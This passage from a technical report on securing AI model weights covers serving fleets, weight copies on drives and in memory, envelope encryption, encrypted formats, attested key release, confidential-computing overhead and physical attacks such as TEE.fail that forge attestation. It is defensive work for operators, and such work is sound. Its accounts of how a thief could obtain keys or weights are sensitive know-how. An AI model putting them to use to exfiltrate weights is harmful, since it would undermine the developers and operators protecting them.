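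AWS also lets operators hibernate the hosts in a warm pool, which saves the contents of their memory to disk. If a host has the weights in its file cache, hibernation may write another copy of them. Operators can avoid this by stopping the hosts instead, but weights on an attached network disk remain there.

Some serving systems keep weights ready without a separate pool. On serverless platforms, which start replicas only when requests arrive, a replica commonly stays active for about four minutes after its last request, according to *Tangram* (2025). The paper's own system leaves the weights in accelerator memory even after the platform releases the replica. The next replica of the same model can then start faster, but the operator can no longer assume that stopping a replica clears its weights from memory.

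Preloading several models on each host multiplies the number of copies. If each host in the example fleet stored five models, the fleet's drives would hold 5,000 copies, and a thief who took over one host could steal all five models.

Alibaba has a strong reason to put many models on each host. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Aegaeon* that 94.1% of the 779 models in the workload they studied received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Their system switches between models so quickly that one GPU can serve up to seven. In a trial deployment with tens of models, it cut the number of GPUs from 1,192 to 213.

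The system keeps a cache of models in each host's memory. The models in Alibaba's workload average 25.1 GB, so one terabyte of memory could hold about 40. Fewer machines hold weights, but each gives a thief access to more models.

*BLITZSCALE* (2024) describes a way to start replicas quickly with far fewer cached copies. The method spreads one copy of the model evenly across the memory of all hosts in a cluster and tracks the copies on GPUs that are serving. In one region of the example fleet, each of the 250 hosts would cache 4 GB instead of a terabyte. A host that isn't serving the model would then hold too little to run it, but a thief could try to request the rest from other hosts.

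### Interruptible and overflow capacity

Cloud providers rent out idle machines at a discount as spot capacity and can take them back at short notice. *ShuntServe* (2026) reports discounts of up to 90%. It also notes that if a model runs across several hosts, losing one stalls the others.

*SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how long groups of 16 spot machines with H100 GPUs lasted on Google Cloud. The median ranged from under one hour in one location to over 20 hours in another. The study focused on jobs such as training and counted a group as lost when Google took back any machine in it, so individual machines lasted longer.

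Suppose 100 of the example fleet's hosts were spot machines that lasted 20 hours on average. The operator would need 120 replacements a day for these hosts alone, more than the 100 a day it planned for the entire fleet. After 30 days, the model could have been on up to 3,700 different machines, counting the original 100 spot hosts and their 3,600 replacements.

Interruptions also come in bursts. In one Google location, 90% of them fell within 85 hours of a 15-day period, so the rate during those hours was almost four times the average. If the operator takes a few hours to clear each cache, the number of uncleared hosts can rise to several times the average that rNL gives. *GFS* (2025) reports eviction rates of 80% and 94% for spot tasks in two separate weeks on a production GPU cluster. Interruptions come with so little warning that an operator can't rely on a clean-up program to finish before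 the machine is gone, so the operator needs storage that becomes unreadable when the machine stops.

Sending overflow requests to other regions also requires more copies. Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs models for customers, can send requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to any supported commercial region, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) announced cross-region inference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with an option to keep requests within one geographic area such as the United States. AWS doesn't say in either announcement where it stores the weights, but a region can answer requests only if its hosts have a copy.

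Operators have reason to copy the model to a region before they need it there. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's systems, estimates that preparing a machine takes about 10 minutes if the region already stores the model and about two hours if the weights have to come from another region. Two hours is too long to wait during a sudden surge, so an operator may keep a copy in the overflow region all year to use it on a few busy days.

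If the example fleet prepared 25 hosts in each of four more regions, it would add four regional copies and 100 copies on host drives. Using another provider would add the same number of copies, along with new administrators, a different storage service and another set of permissions. The break-in at Fireworks AI on 24 October 2026 came through an outside provider of this kind.

### Earlier versions kept for rollback

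An operator can roll back a faulty version fastest if the old one is still on every host. Keeping two earlier versions would raise the example fleet's drive copies from 1,000 to 3,000. Each retired host would also have three models on its drives instead of one.

Old versions can stay in the four regional stores instead. If hosts pass pieces to one another, they could fetch the old version in little more than 80 seconds under ideal conditions. Loading it into the accelerators takes the same time either way. For most services, having 2,000 fewer copies seems worth a few minutes' delay in a rare rollback.

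Some operators start the new version on a second set of hosts and move users over before stopping the old one. This briefly doubles the number of hosts in the example fleet. Two such releases in a month could add 2,000 drives to the 4,000 that have held the model, unless the operator reuses the same extra machines.

### Whole models and shards

When a model is too large for one accelerator, each accelerator loads a part of it, called a shard. If a replica fits on one host, that host's accelerators together hold the entire model. One 270-billion-parameter model at Alibaba runs on eight GPUs, which a single server can provide. Jaiswal and colleagues cite a GPT-3 model that may need nine H100s. With eight GPUs per server, a replica of that model would span two hosts, and neither would hold all the weights in its accelerators.

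Both hosts' drives may still hold the complete model. Developers usually divide a checkpoint into files of a convenient size, without knowing how an operator will split the model. Many engines give each accelerator a slice of every layer, so a host needs some data from nearly every file. The simplest solution is for each host to download everything and load only the slices it needs. The host can then take over any other part of the replica after a failure.

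An operator can avoid putting the whole model on every host by saving it as separate shards and sending each host only its own. If each replica in the example fleet ran on four hosts, the accelerators would hold 250 complete copies in total. The drives would hold 1,000 complete copies if every host downloaded the whole model, or 1,000 quarter-copies if each host received only its shard.

A thief would then need all four quarters. Ten retired, uncleared drives obtained at random would include a full set about 78% of the time. Sharding therefore protects well against the loss of a single drive, but much less if the operator often disposes of drives without clearing them.

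Replicas that do different parts of the work can still each need all the weights. ByteDance uses some replicas to process users' prompts and others to generate the answers. Both tasks need every layer, so each replica holds a complete model. For some models, ByteDance also runs the attention and feed-forward layers on separate machines when processing prompts, and those machines need only part of the weights.

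### The case for short-lived hosts

Frequent replacement also helps security because a new host starts from a clean image, without any software that an intruder installed on the old one. The operator can also fix a flaw across the fleet by updating the image and replacing the hosts.

How long an intruder can stay on a host depends on which hosts the operator replaces first. If the operator replaces a random 10% each day, about 48% of compromised hosts are still in service after a week and 4% after 30 days. If it always replaces the oldest 10%, no host lasts longer than ten days. Both methods require the same number of downloads, so replacing the oldest hosts first is better.

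A ten-day limit mainly hinders slow thefts. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief needs about 2 hours and 13 minutes to send out the model. A thief who stays at 10 megabits per second to avoid notice needs 9.3 days. About 38% of hosts would still be in service that long after a break-in if hosts are replaced at random, but only about 7% would be if the oldest are replaced first. However, a thief who can break into the next host in the same way can resume the transfer where it stopped.

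These benefits depend on the host's storage becoming unreadable and its credentials becoming invalid when the host is replaced. If the old drive still holds a readable copy of the weights, replacing the host removes the intruder, but whoever gets the drive next can take the weights. The same is true of a network disk that is kept after its host is gone. On a rented physical server, altered firmware can also remain in place when the server passes to another customer.

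A stolen credential may still work after its host is gone. The formula rNL also gives the number of retired hosts' credentials that are still valid, with L as the time a credential has left when its host retires. If hosts in the example fleet renewed their 12-hour registry tokens until they retired, up to 50 tokens from retired hosts would be valid at any moment. If each host instead had its own long-lasting key with an average of 80 days left, 8,000 keys would be valid. The operator should revoke a host's identity when it terminates the host, and make sure the registry and object store stop accepting any tokens already issued to that host.

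Replacing hosts can even help an attacker who has changed the image or the deployment settings, because every new host starts with the attacker's code. If a fleet replaces its oldest 10% of hosts each day, every host would be compromised after ten days. Signed images prevent this if the deployment system can't use the signing key.

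## Encrypting weight files

After 30 days, up to 4,000 drives in the example fleet have held the model, and the operator has to clear every one that leaves service. If the operator encrypts the weight files before uploading them, those drives never have to hold a readable copy.

### Encrypting the store or the file

With storage-level encryption, the store decrypts the weights for every authorised reader. Some object stores also require the reader to have permission to use the encryption key, so a thief needs two permissions instead of one, but the host still receives plaintext.

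If the developer encrypts the weight files themselves, every store, cache and peer handles only ciphertext until a host decrypts it. A thief with a fleet-wide registry token could still download all 20 models in the example registry, but would get 20 TB of ciphertext. If each model had a separate key, the thief would need all 20 keys to read everything.

In the example fleet, encryption would cover the master copy, the four regional copies and the 1,000 copies on host drives. Linux's file cache would also hold ciphertext, because it keeps files as they are on the drive. The 1,000 copies in accelerator memory would stay in plaintext, and the program that loads the weights may keep another 1,000 plaintext copies in host memory. The fleet would then have 1,000 to 2,000 readable copies instead of up to 3,005. These counts assume that hosts decrypt the weights into memory. If a startup script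 writes the decrypted file to each host's drive instead, that adds back 1,000 readable copies.

### How envelope encryption works

Envelope encryption takes six steps:

1. The machine that packages the model generates a random data key, usually 32 bytes long.
2. It splits the weight file into chunks and encrypts each with the data key. Authenticated encryption also produces a short tag for each chunk, which lets a host detect any change.
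3. It sends the data key to a key management service. The service encrypts, or wraps, the data key with a wrapping key and returns the result.
4. It stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted file and deletes its own plaintext copy of the data key.
5. When a replica starts, its host sends the wrapped key to the service. If the service's policy allows it, the service unwraps the data key and returns it.
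6. The host decrypts each chunk and rejects any chunk whose tag doesn't match.

The service handles only 32 bytes, however large the model is, and the wrapping key never leaves it.

An operator can let several recipients decrypt the same file by wrapping its data key separately for each one. The IETF's *SAFE* (2026), a draft file format, stores one wrapped copy of the key per recipient. The example fleet could use four wrapping keys, one per region. All regions would share the same terabyte of ciphertext, but the operator could cut off one region by disabling its wrapping key.

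### Why the file has to be split

AES-GCM, the most common form of authenticated encryption, turns a key and a nonce (a number that must never repeat under the same key) into a stream of random-looking bytes. It combines this stream with the data to produce the ciphertext. A 32-bit counter numbers the stream's 16-byte blocks. If the counter started over, the stream would repeat.

The standard therefore limits each combination of key and nonce to 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, as Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, points out in correcting an error of one byte in an internet standard. That is just under 64 GiB, or 68.7 GB. For the example fleet's model:

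1,000 GB ÷ 68.7 GB ≈ 14.6

The operator needs at least 15 chunks, each with its own nonce or its own key.

Much smaller chunks are more practical. The tag covers a whole chunk, so a host can't trust any of the chunk until it has processed all of it. With chunks of 2 MiB, the host can check data almost as soon as it arrives and spread the work over many cores. One terabyte then has about 477,000 chunks, but their 16-byte tags take up less than 8 MB in total.

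If two chunks share a key and a nonce, they also share a stream. Combining their ciphertexts cancels the stream out and leaves the difference between the two sets of weights. Suppose a company uses the same data key for every release and numbers the chunks from zero each time, so the nonces repeat. If one old version leaks or is published, a thief who has the ciphertexts can calculate the corresponding parts of every other version without the key. Reusing a nonce with the same key also lets an attacker work out the secret value behind the tags and forge chunks that pass the check.

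A fresh data key for each file prevents this kind of reuse between releases, and counting the chunks prevents it within a file. Key services face the same problem because they use one wrapping key many times. AWS says its service derives a new key for each request from the wrapping key and a random number, then also picks a random nonce. NIST's *SP 800-38D Rev. 1 (Draft)* (2025), a draft revision of the AES-GCM standard, cites several proposals for longer nonces, which would make accidental repeats less likely.

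### CryptoTensors

Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores weights as tensors, which are blocks of numbers such as one matrix from one layer. A header at the start of the file lists each tensor's name, shape and position. If a developer encrypts the whole file, an inference engine must decrypt the header before it can find a tensor, and existing tools can't read the file.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an encrypted version of the format that leaves the header readable. Each tensor has its own random data key. A master key encrypts the data keys, and the header stores the encrypted keys. An encrypted tensor takes up the same space as the original, so the tensor positions listed in the header remain correct. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 707 tensors, encryption added only 178 KB.

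A thief can read the layers' names and shapes in the header and work out much of the model's architecture from them. RAND lists the architecture among the things a thief needs. The CryptoTensors documentation for the current library states in one place that the master key encrypts the entire header. This is probably an error and should refer to the data keys, because the same page describes the header as ordinary text.

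Version 2 of the file format splits each tensor into 2 MiB chunks. According to the CryptoTensors source code, the library adds each chunk's number to the tensor's starting nonce and stops with an error if the result would overflow.

The developer signs the header so that the loader can detect changes to the wrapped keys or access policy in it. But the header also contains the location of the key for checking the signature. An attacker who replaces the header could point the loader to a different key, so the operator should set the list of accepted signing keys in the loader's own settings.

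The loader on the host checks one part of the access policy, such as whether it is running on an approved device, and the key service checks the other part before it releases the master key. A thief who controls the host could run a modified loader that skips its check, so the real protection comes from the key service's check.

In CryptoTensors, the key service sends the master key to the host, rather than keeping it and unwrapping the data keys itself. A thief on that host can then unwrap the data keys of every file that uses the same master key, so an operator should use a different master key for each version of each model. Zhu and colleagues assume that the key service is trustworthy and don't cover how to protect it, so their design doesn't protect the weights if that service is compromised.

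The tests covered six Qwen3 models in vLLM, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Once running, encrypted models stayed within 3% of normal speed, but they took 6 to 20 times as long to load. The largest model's loading time rose from 7.6 to 112 seconds.

Decryption accounted for little of the delay. A tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds to load, including 0.055 seconds for decryption. Nearly all the rest went to copying data and converting it for Python. The current documentation describes a way to pass the decrypted data to Python without one of those copies.

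The slowdown from encryption would also probably be proportionally smaller in a real cold start than in the test. The models were on a hard disk, which would need several minutes to read the largest one, at about 66 GB, so a load time of 7.6 seconds is possible only if the file was already in the host's memory. On a host that still had to fetch the file, encryption would be a smaller part of the wait.

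The test library would still be too slow for a very large model. It loaded the 32-billion-parameter model at about 0.6 GB per second, and at that rate the example fleet's model would take 28 minutes to load.

CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some of a model's tensors. Encrypting 10% of them made saving a model take about 5% longer. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, and cite research showing that a small share of the weights accounts for much of a model's performance. They didn't test how well a thief could repair a model from the unencrypted 90%. Partial encryption makes sense for a company that adds its own layers to a public model, but a developer whose whole model is secret should encrypt all of it.

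### Tensorizer and encrypted container layers

CoreWeave's Tensorizer is a format for loading models quickly from an object store, with optional encryption. According to vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*, the engine can load encrypted Tensorizer files straight to the accelerator, which uses less host memory. CoreWeave's *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026) explains that the software encrypts the weights but not the tensors' names and shapes, the same choice Zhu and colleagues made.

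Its short example generates a random key and saves it unencrypted in a file. Anyone who copies that example into production has to protect the key file as carefully as the weights. An operator can use a key management service to encrypt the key before saving it, but has to add that step.

Operators that package weights in container images can encrypt the layers. containerd's *imgcrypt* (2024) extension decrypts them on the host. Debian's *encryption.go*, part of the underlying library, stores the wrapped keys in annotations on each layer's entry in the image manifest.

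The decoder passes an unencrypted layer to the runtime, which unpacks it to the drive. The compressed copy on the host stays encrypted, but the unpacked copy is plaintext. Users of nerdctl, a command-line tool for containerd, also store their private keys in a directory on the host, so a thief with root access can find both the key and the plaintext on the same machine. Developers encrypt an image after building it, so the build runner and the builder cache still hold readable weights.

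| | CryptoTensors | Tensorizer | Encrypted layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305 | A modified XSalsa20-Poly1305 | AES-CTR with a separate authentication code |
| Place of the wrapped keys | Header of the weight file | Up to the operator | Image manifest |
| Information left readable | Tensor names and shapes | Tensor names and shapes | Image settings, such as environment variables |
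| Plaintext on the host | In memory | In memory | In memory and on the drive |

CoreWeave and *package blockcipher* give the ciphers in the last two columns. All three combinations are sound if the software uses them correctly, so the last row matters more than the choice among them. In the example fleet, encrypted layers would leave readable copies on 1,000 drives, and either of the other two formats can avoid this.

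### What decryption costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured AES-GCM at about 13.9 GB per second on one core of an Intel Xeon 6767P, a current server processor. For the example fleet's model:

1,000 GB ÷ 13.9 GB/s ≈ 72 s

Sixteen cores would need about 4.5 seconds if they all ran at that speed.

A host can shorten the wait further by decrypting each chunk while it downloads the next. A network link of 100 gigabits per second delivers 12.5 GB per second, and one of these fast cores can decrypt at that rate, so decryption adds almost nothing to the 80-second download. Storage that delivers 50 GB per second, as in Yuan and colleagues' tests, would need four cores.

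Decrypting a release on all 1,000 hosts takes 1,000 × 72 seconds, or 20 core-hours. The 100 hosts that join each day add two core-hours. Both amounts are tiny for a fleet of this size, so an operator whose encrypted models load slowly should check how its software copies data before suspecting the cipher.

A host that uses confidential computing also encrypts the weights again to send them to the accelerator. Asad and Grunseid measured this step at about 10 GB per second and found that each accelerator uses only one core at a time for it. If all eight accelerators load their shares in parallel at that rate, the step takes at least 12.5 seconds.

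Accelerators can decrypt data too. If they decrypted the weights, the weights would cross the PCIe link as ciphertext and never be readable in the host's ordinary memory. The host would still need to protect the key that it gives to the accelerator. Speed is a weaker reason to use accelerators. *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs for Secure, Policy-Based Access* (2026), a paper about astronomical data, cites a benchmark in which GPUs were about 15 times as fast as a multi-core desktop processor, but ordinary cores can already decrypt weights as fast as the network delivers them.

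### Caches, peers and repeated data

Caches and peers can pass on an encrypted file without having the key. The registry's digest covers the ciphertext, so hosts can check downloaded files as usual before they have the key.

Encryption can interfere with deduplication, in which a system stores or sends identical data only once. Suppose a new version of a 1 TB model changes tensors that make up 10% of its size. Without encryption, a system that detects the unchanged tensors could send each host only 100 GB. If the developer encrypts the whole model again with new keys, every tensor looks different, and each host has to download the full 1 TB. For a release to 1,000 hosts, this increases the total transfer from 100 TB to 1,000 TB.

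With a key for each tensor, the developer can avoid this by copying the unchanged tensors into the new version in encrypted form, along with their keys and nonces. This is safe because encrypting the same data with the same key and nonce gives the same ciphertext, which reveals nothing new. But anyone who kept the old data keys can then read 90% of the new version. A developer that retrains the whole model for each release changes nearly every tensor, so it gains nothing from copying and can use new keys throughout.

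### Replacing keys

Replacing a wrapping key takes little work because the encrypted weights stay the same. In a process called rewrapping, the key service decrypts each data key with the old wrapping key and encrypts it with the new one. According to HashiCorp, which makes the key management software Vault, a program without special privileges can request rewrapping. The program sends a wrapped key and receives a newly wrapped one without seeing the data key. The *Key Re-wrapping Guide* for a small open-source tool built on Vault shows that rewrapping creates new key files and leaves the data files unchanged.

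When an operator rewraps keys across a fleet, the amount of data to replace depends on where the wrapped keys are stored. If they are in a separate file or an image manifest, the operator replaces a few kilobytes. CryptoTensors stores them in the header of each weight file. The library includes functions for rewrapping, but a new header changes the file's digest and needs a new signature. If the example model consists of 200 files, they all get new digests, and a registry or peer network that works with whole files would treat them as a terabyte of new data.

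Rewrapping also can't take back a data key that a host has already received. If a data key leaks, the operator has to encrypt the weights again with a new one and replace the master copy, the four regional copies and 1,000 copies on drives, which is as much work as a full release. Old versions that use the same key also have to be re-encrypted and replaced.

Replacing the data key protects only against a thief who has the key but hasn't yet copied the encrypted file, because the old key still opens the old ciphertext. An operator that uses new data keys for every release replaces them regularly without sending any extra data, since it has to send out a new terabyte anyway.

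### Disabling old copies

An operator can make every encrypted copy of a retired version unreadable by destroying the wrapping key, without having to find copies that may be on retired drives, in old snapshots or in forgotten mirrors. If the example fleet takes two weeks to clear its caches, 1,400 retired hosts still hold weights. Destroying the old version's key once the fleet has moved to a new version covers all the encrypted copies of the old version on those hosts.

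This requires a separate wrapping key for each version. The key has to exist while its version is in service, so anyone who can get the key released can still read encrypted copies of that version on retired drives. Keeping a version for rollback also means keeping its key.

Vault has a similar control that doesn't destroy a key. An administrator can set a minimum key version, and Vault refuses to decrypt anything encrypted with an older one. In HashiCorp's example, the current key is version five and Vault still accepts versions three and four, but not one or two. If the operator has rewrapped the data keys of the models it still uses, raising the minimum stops Vault from decrypting old backups of the wrapped keys. The administrator can reverse the setting, which is useful after a mistake but makes the control weaker than destroying the key.

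Anyone destroying the wrapping key also has to destroy every copy of it, including those in backups of the key service. Cloud providers often wait several days before deleting a key so that customers can change their minds, and an administrator could restore access during that time. A host that has saved the data key can still decrypt its copy of the weights after the wrapping key is gone.

Plaintext copies remain readable whatever happens to the keys. They include unpacked container layers, files that a startup script decrypted to the drive, and crash dumps that contain weights. If the example fleet keeps 32 unencrypted snapshots of running replicas, totaling 32 TB, destroying the wrapping key does not protect them, and the operator has to find and delete each one.

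## Releasing decryption keys to hosts

Encrypted weight files are only as secure as the key service that protects their key. Whenever a replica starts in the example fleet, its host sends the service a request to unwrap the data key. Under identity-only release, the service checks only the host's workload identity. Under attested release, it also requires attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of what software the machine is running.

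### What a stolen credential gains

With identity-only release, the key service checks the credential in a request but not the machine that sent it. A thief who copies the credential from a host or a log can use it from any computer that can connect to the service. The same identity can often also download the encrypted files, so the thief can decrypt the model. The operator can limit the service to requests from the fleet's own network addresses, but a thief who controls any host in the fleet can send the request from there.

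With attested release, the serving program runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM). The processor prevents the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading this VM's memory. The key service requests a signed report on the processor, the accelerators, the software that started the VM and the program that will load the weights. It then encrypts the key so that only this VM can decrypt it.

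| What the thief has | Identity-only release | Attested release |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen credential | Key | No key |
| A stolen credential and root on a serving host, outside the VM | Key | No key |
| Control of the approved serving program, through a flaw in it | Key | Key |
| Permission to edit the release policy | Key | Key |
| A stolen credential and a forged report | Key | Key, unless the service accepts only listed processors |

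The second row assumes that the policy names the approved software. If the policy requires only genuine hardware, a thief can rent a server with the right processor, run their own program in a real confidential VM and receive the key.

The fourth row comes from *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In the guide's example, an attacker takes over a company's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in S3 and edits the key's policy to allow decryption. An operator therefore has to restrict who can edit the policy as tightly as who can decrypt the weights, for example by requiring a second person to approve every policy change.

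### From nonce to key

Trustee, the key-release software of the open-source Confidential Containers project, follows much the same design as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's. For a host with NVIDIA accelerators, an attested release can go as follows:

1. The host starts the confidential VM and attaches the accelerators in confidential mode. The processor records a measurement, which is a hash of the software that the VM starts with.
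2. The VM contacts Trustee, which replies with a nonce, in this case a random number for a single release.
3. The VM creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It asks the processor for a signed report that contains the measurement and a hash of the nonce and the public key.
4. The VM also collects a signed report from each accelerator, which covers its firmware and shows whether confidential mode is on.
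5. Trustee checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements match approved values.
6. If the release policy allows it, Trustee encrypts the key with the VM's public key and sends it.
7. The VM decrypts the key with its private key, decrypts the weights, and sends them to the accelerators over an encrypted link.

The request for the key passes through programs on the host that the operator doesn't have to trust. These programs can block or delay the request, but they can't read the key.

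Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the temporary public key but not a nonce. The public key alone makes a copied report useless to anyone who doesn't have the matching private key. A nonce also stops a thief who has stolen a VM's private key from reusing that VM's old report.

Trustee typically releases a stored secret, as the key service in CryptoTensors does, so the operator again needs a separate key for each version of each model.

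A measurement normally describes the software as it was when it started. If an attacker later exploits a flaw to break into the serving program, the measurement stays the same, and the VM can still pass a new check. The measurement also has to cover everything that can read the weights. If the VM downloads the inference engine after it starts, the approved startup software has to check the engine's digest or signature before running it.

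### Where the plaintext exists

While a host with NVIDIA accelerators loads the model, programs inside the protected area can read plaintext in both the VM's memory and the accelerators' memory. The processor encrypts the VM's data before it reaches the memory chips. The host's operating system and hypervisor handle only ciphertext. The PCIe link also carries only ciphertext, as do the NVLink connections between accelerators when the operator uses Blackwell's multi-accelerator mode.

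Sources disagree about whether weights remain encrypted in accelerator memory. Asad and Grunseid state that they do. Jain and colleagues, and Yin and Wang (2026) in *The Serialized Bridge*, state that the accelerator restricts access to its memory but doesn't encrypt it. This second account is more likely because both papers explain how the restriction works. It also fits Yin and Wang's finding that calculations inside the accelerator run at 99.8% of normal speed.

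Anyone with root inside the VM can read the weights. An approved image that lets engineers log in, or includes a monitoring agent with broad privileges, gives those people and programs the same access they would have on an ordinary host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that an attacker can inspect a VM running in debug mode, so the release policy should reject any report that shows debugging enabled.

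Their guide describes an alternative in which the accelerator obtains the key itself, after the key service checks the accelerator's own report. The host's processor then handles only ciphertext and doesn't need a confidential VM. Another design attaches an accelerator without a confidential mode to a protected VM. The weights then cross the link to the accelerator in plaintext, and the operator has to rely on the hardware or hypervisor to keep other programs away from it.

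### What confidential computing costs

Jain and colleagues cite two earlier papers for their figure of roughly 10 to 20%. One of them, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8% on NVIDIA's H100, which is below that range. On CPUs, it measured overheads of up to 10% in throughput and 20% in latency.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger loss on one H100 in Google's cloud, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. TDX is Intel's technology for confidential VMs. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one, but they calculated these as percentages of the slower, confidential throughput. As percentages of ordinary throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The time to the first token rose by 22% and 28%. The larger model also reached its limit at about 32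 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so tests at light load would have overstated its capacity.

Results for the newer Blackwell accelerators vary even more:

| Accelerators | Conditions | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| One H100 | Fixed request rates | 15.0% and 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Four or eight B200s | Tuned software, long answers | 1.5% and about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
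| Eight B200s | Tuned software, short answers | About 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Standard software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B300 | Standard software, heavy load | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300 | Limited request rate | About 1% | Yin and Wang |

Confidential computing slows inference mainly by delaying data transfers, and much of the slowdown depends on software. Inference engines normally overlap many small transfers between the processor and the accelerator. In confidential mode, those transfers run one at a time, and Yin and Wang measured a setup time of about 330 microseconds for each. On a B300, they raised vLLM's output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second by turning off a scheduling feature that relies on overlap. The same server produced 4,522 tokens per second without confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid reduced the slowdown on a single accelerator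 to under 1% with modified software.

When a model runs on several accelerators, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that software can't remove. This affects short answers most, because processing the prompt involves a lot of this traffic and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on NVIDIA's H200 the overhead also shrinks as batches and inputs grow.

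Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which develops software for confidential VMs, so both pairs have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable. Yin and Wang also ran most of their B300 tests only once. But the pattern is consistent, and 10 to 20% is a sensible first estimate of the overhead for an operator using standard software, though it will be lower for a well-tuned service with long answers and higher for some untuned ones.

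To handle the same traffic, the example fleet would need about 31 more hosts at a 3% loss and 250 more at a 20% loss. Each added host would hold another plaintext copy of the weights in accelerator memory, so tuning the software to reduce the loss also reduces the number of copies.

### Hardware and set-ups without support

NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode commercially with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Older accelerators such as the A100 lack it. An operator that serves the same model on several kinds of chip has to check that each one supports confidential mode. Jain and colleagues point out that when a replica spans several hosts, a single host without support breaks the replica's protection.

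On Hopper servers, the multi-accelerator mode gives one customer the whole group. With the B300, an operator can divide a server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight accelerators. Yin and Wang ran two groups of two side by side and measured 510 GB per second between the accelerators in a group. They could not run calculations on a group of eight, which they attribute to a software fault. Asad and Grunseid did run calculations on a group of eight B200s.

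Attestation lets the customer check the VM and each accelerator in these groups, but not the host software that sets up the groups or the routing tables in the switches between the accelerators. Yin and Wang note that a customer using a single accelerator doesn't depend on either.

Confidential computing also doesn't protect data that leaves NVIDIA's own interconnect. According to Jain and colleagues, the largest unit it protects is one Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and it doesn't encrypt the InfiniBand or Ethernet traffic between racks. The operator has to encrypt that traffic separately.

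In the set-up that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode also blocks direct RDMA transfers to and from accelerator memory, so tools such as NVIDIA's ModelExpress can't copy weights straight from one host's accelerators to another's. Hosts can still exchange encrypted files. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices to confidential VMs, to make direct transfers possible, but their hardware and drivers don't support TDISP yet.

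### Physical attacks on attestation

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption that confidential VMs depend on. Each uses an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot.

Server processors encrypt data on its way to memory without using a fresh nonce for every write, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. They also don't detect when someone puts old ciphertext back. An attacker can use these weaknesses to work out or replace protected data without breaking the cipher.

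| Attack | Memory type | Systems attacked | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

SGX is Intel's older technology for protecting a single program, and SEV-SNP is AMD's for confidential VMs. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* explains that WireTap intercepts the data passing between the processor and its memory, and that Battering RAM also interferes with that data. According to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025), Battering RAM's interposer makes two addresses refer to the same memory cell while the server is running. The attacker can then read and write memory that SGX protects, and falsify attestation for SEV-SNP. KU Leuven, the university where some of the researchers work, says the attack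 extracted sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers.

TEE.fail matters most for serving hosts because it works on current DDR5 servers. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they used the attack to extract the key an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestation reports. The processor had Intel's fully trusted status at the time. With that key, they could sign false reports on any computer.

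They could also present another machine's NVIDIA report as their own. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, Phala's software for confidential VMs. The applications passed both checks while running without any hardware protection.

A thief can get a model's key without touching the operator's servers if the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor. The thief extracts an attestation key from a server of their own and uses it to sign a report that describes the operator's approved software. The key service then encrypts the model's key for the thief's computer. An operator that adds attestation should therefore keep checking workload identities, so that the thief has to steal a credential as well.

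Chuang and colleagues suggest a stronger defence, in which the service releases keys only to specific processors known to be in secure places. In the example fleet, the list of approved processors would have 1,000 entries, and 100 of them would change every day. The operator could update the list automatically from its purchase and installation records, but would have to get the identities of processors in rented machines from the provider.

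The list doesn't stop someone with physical access to a listed server, such as a data centre technician who has also taken over the host's kernel. Chuang and colleagues took one application's secret key from protected memory without using Intel's attestation key. A similar attack might extract a model's data key, though they didn't test this. They also extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a newer AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor.

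Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations for these physical attacks, SC Media reports. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and maintains that such attacks are outside what its technology is meant to prevent. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update (a change to the processor's internal software) can't change how current processors encrypt memory. AMD also considers the attacks out of scope, according to Chuang and colleagues.

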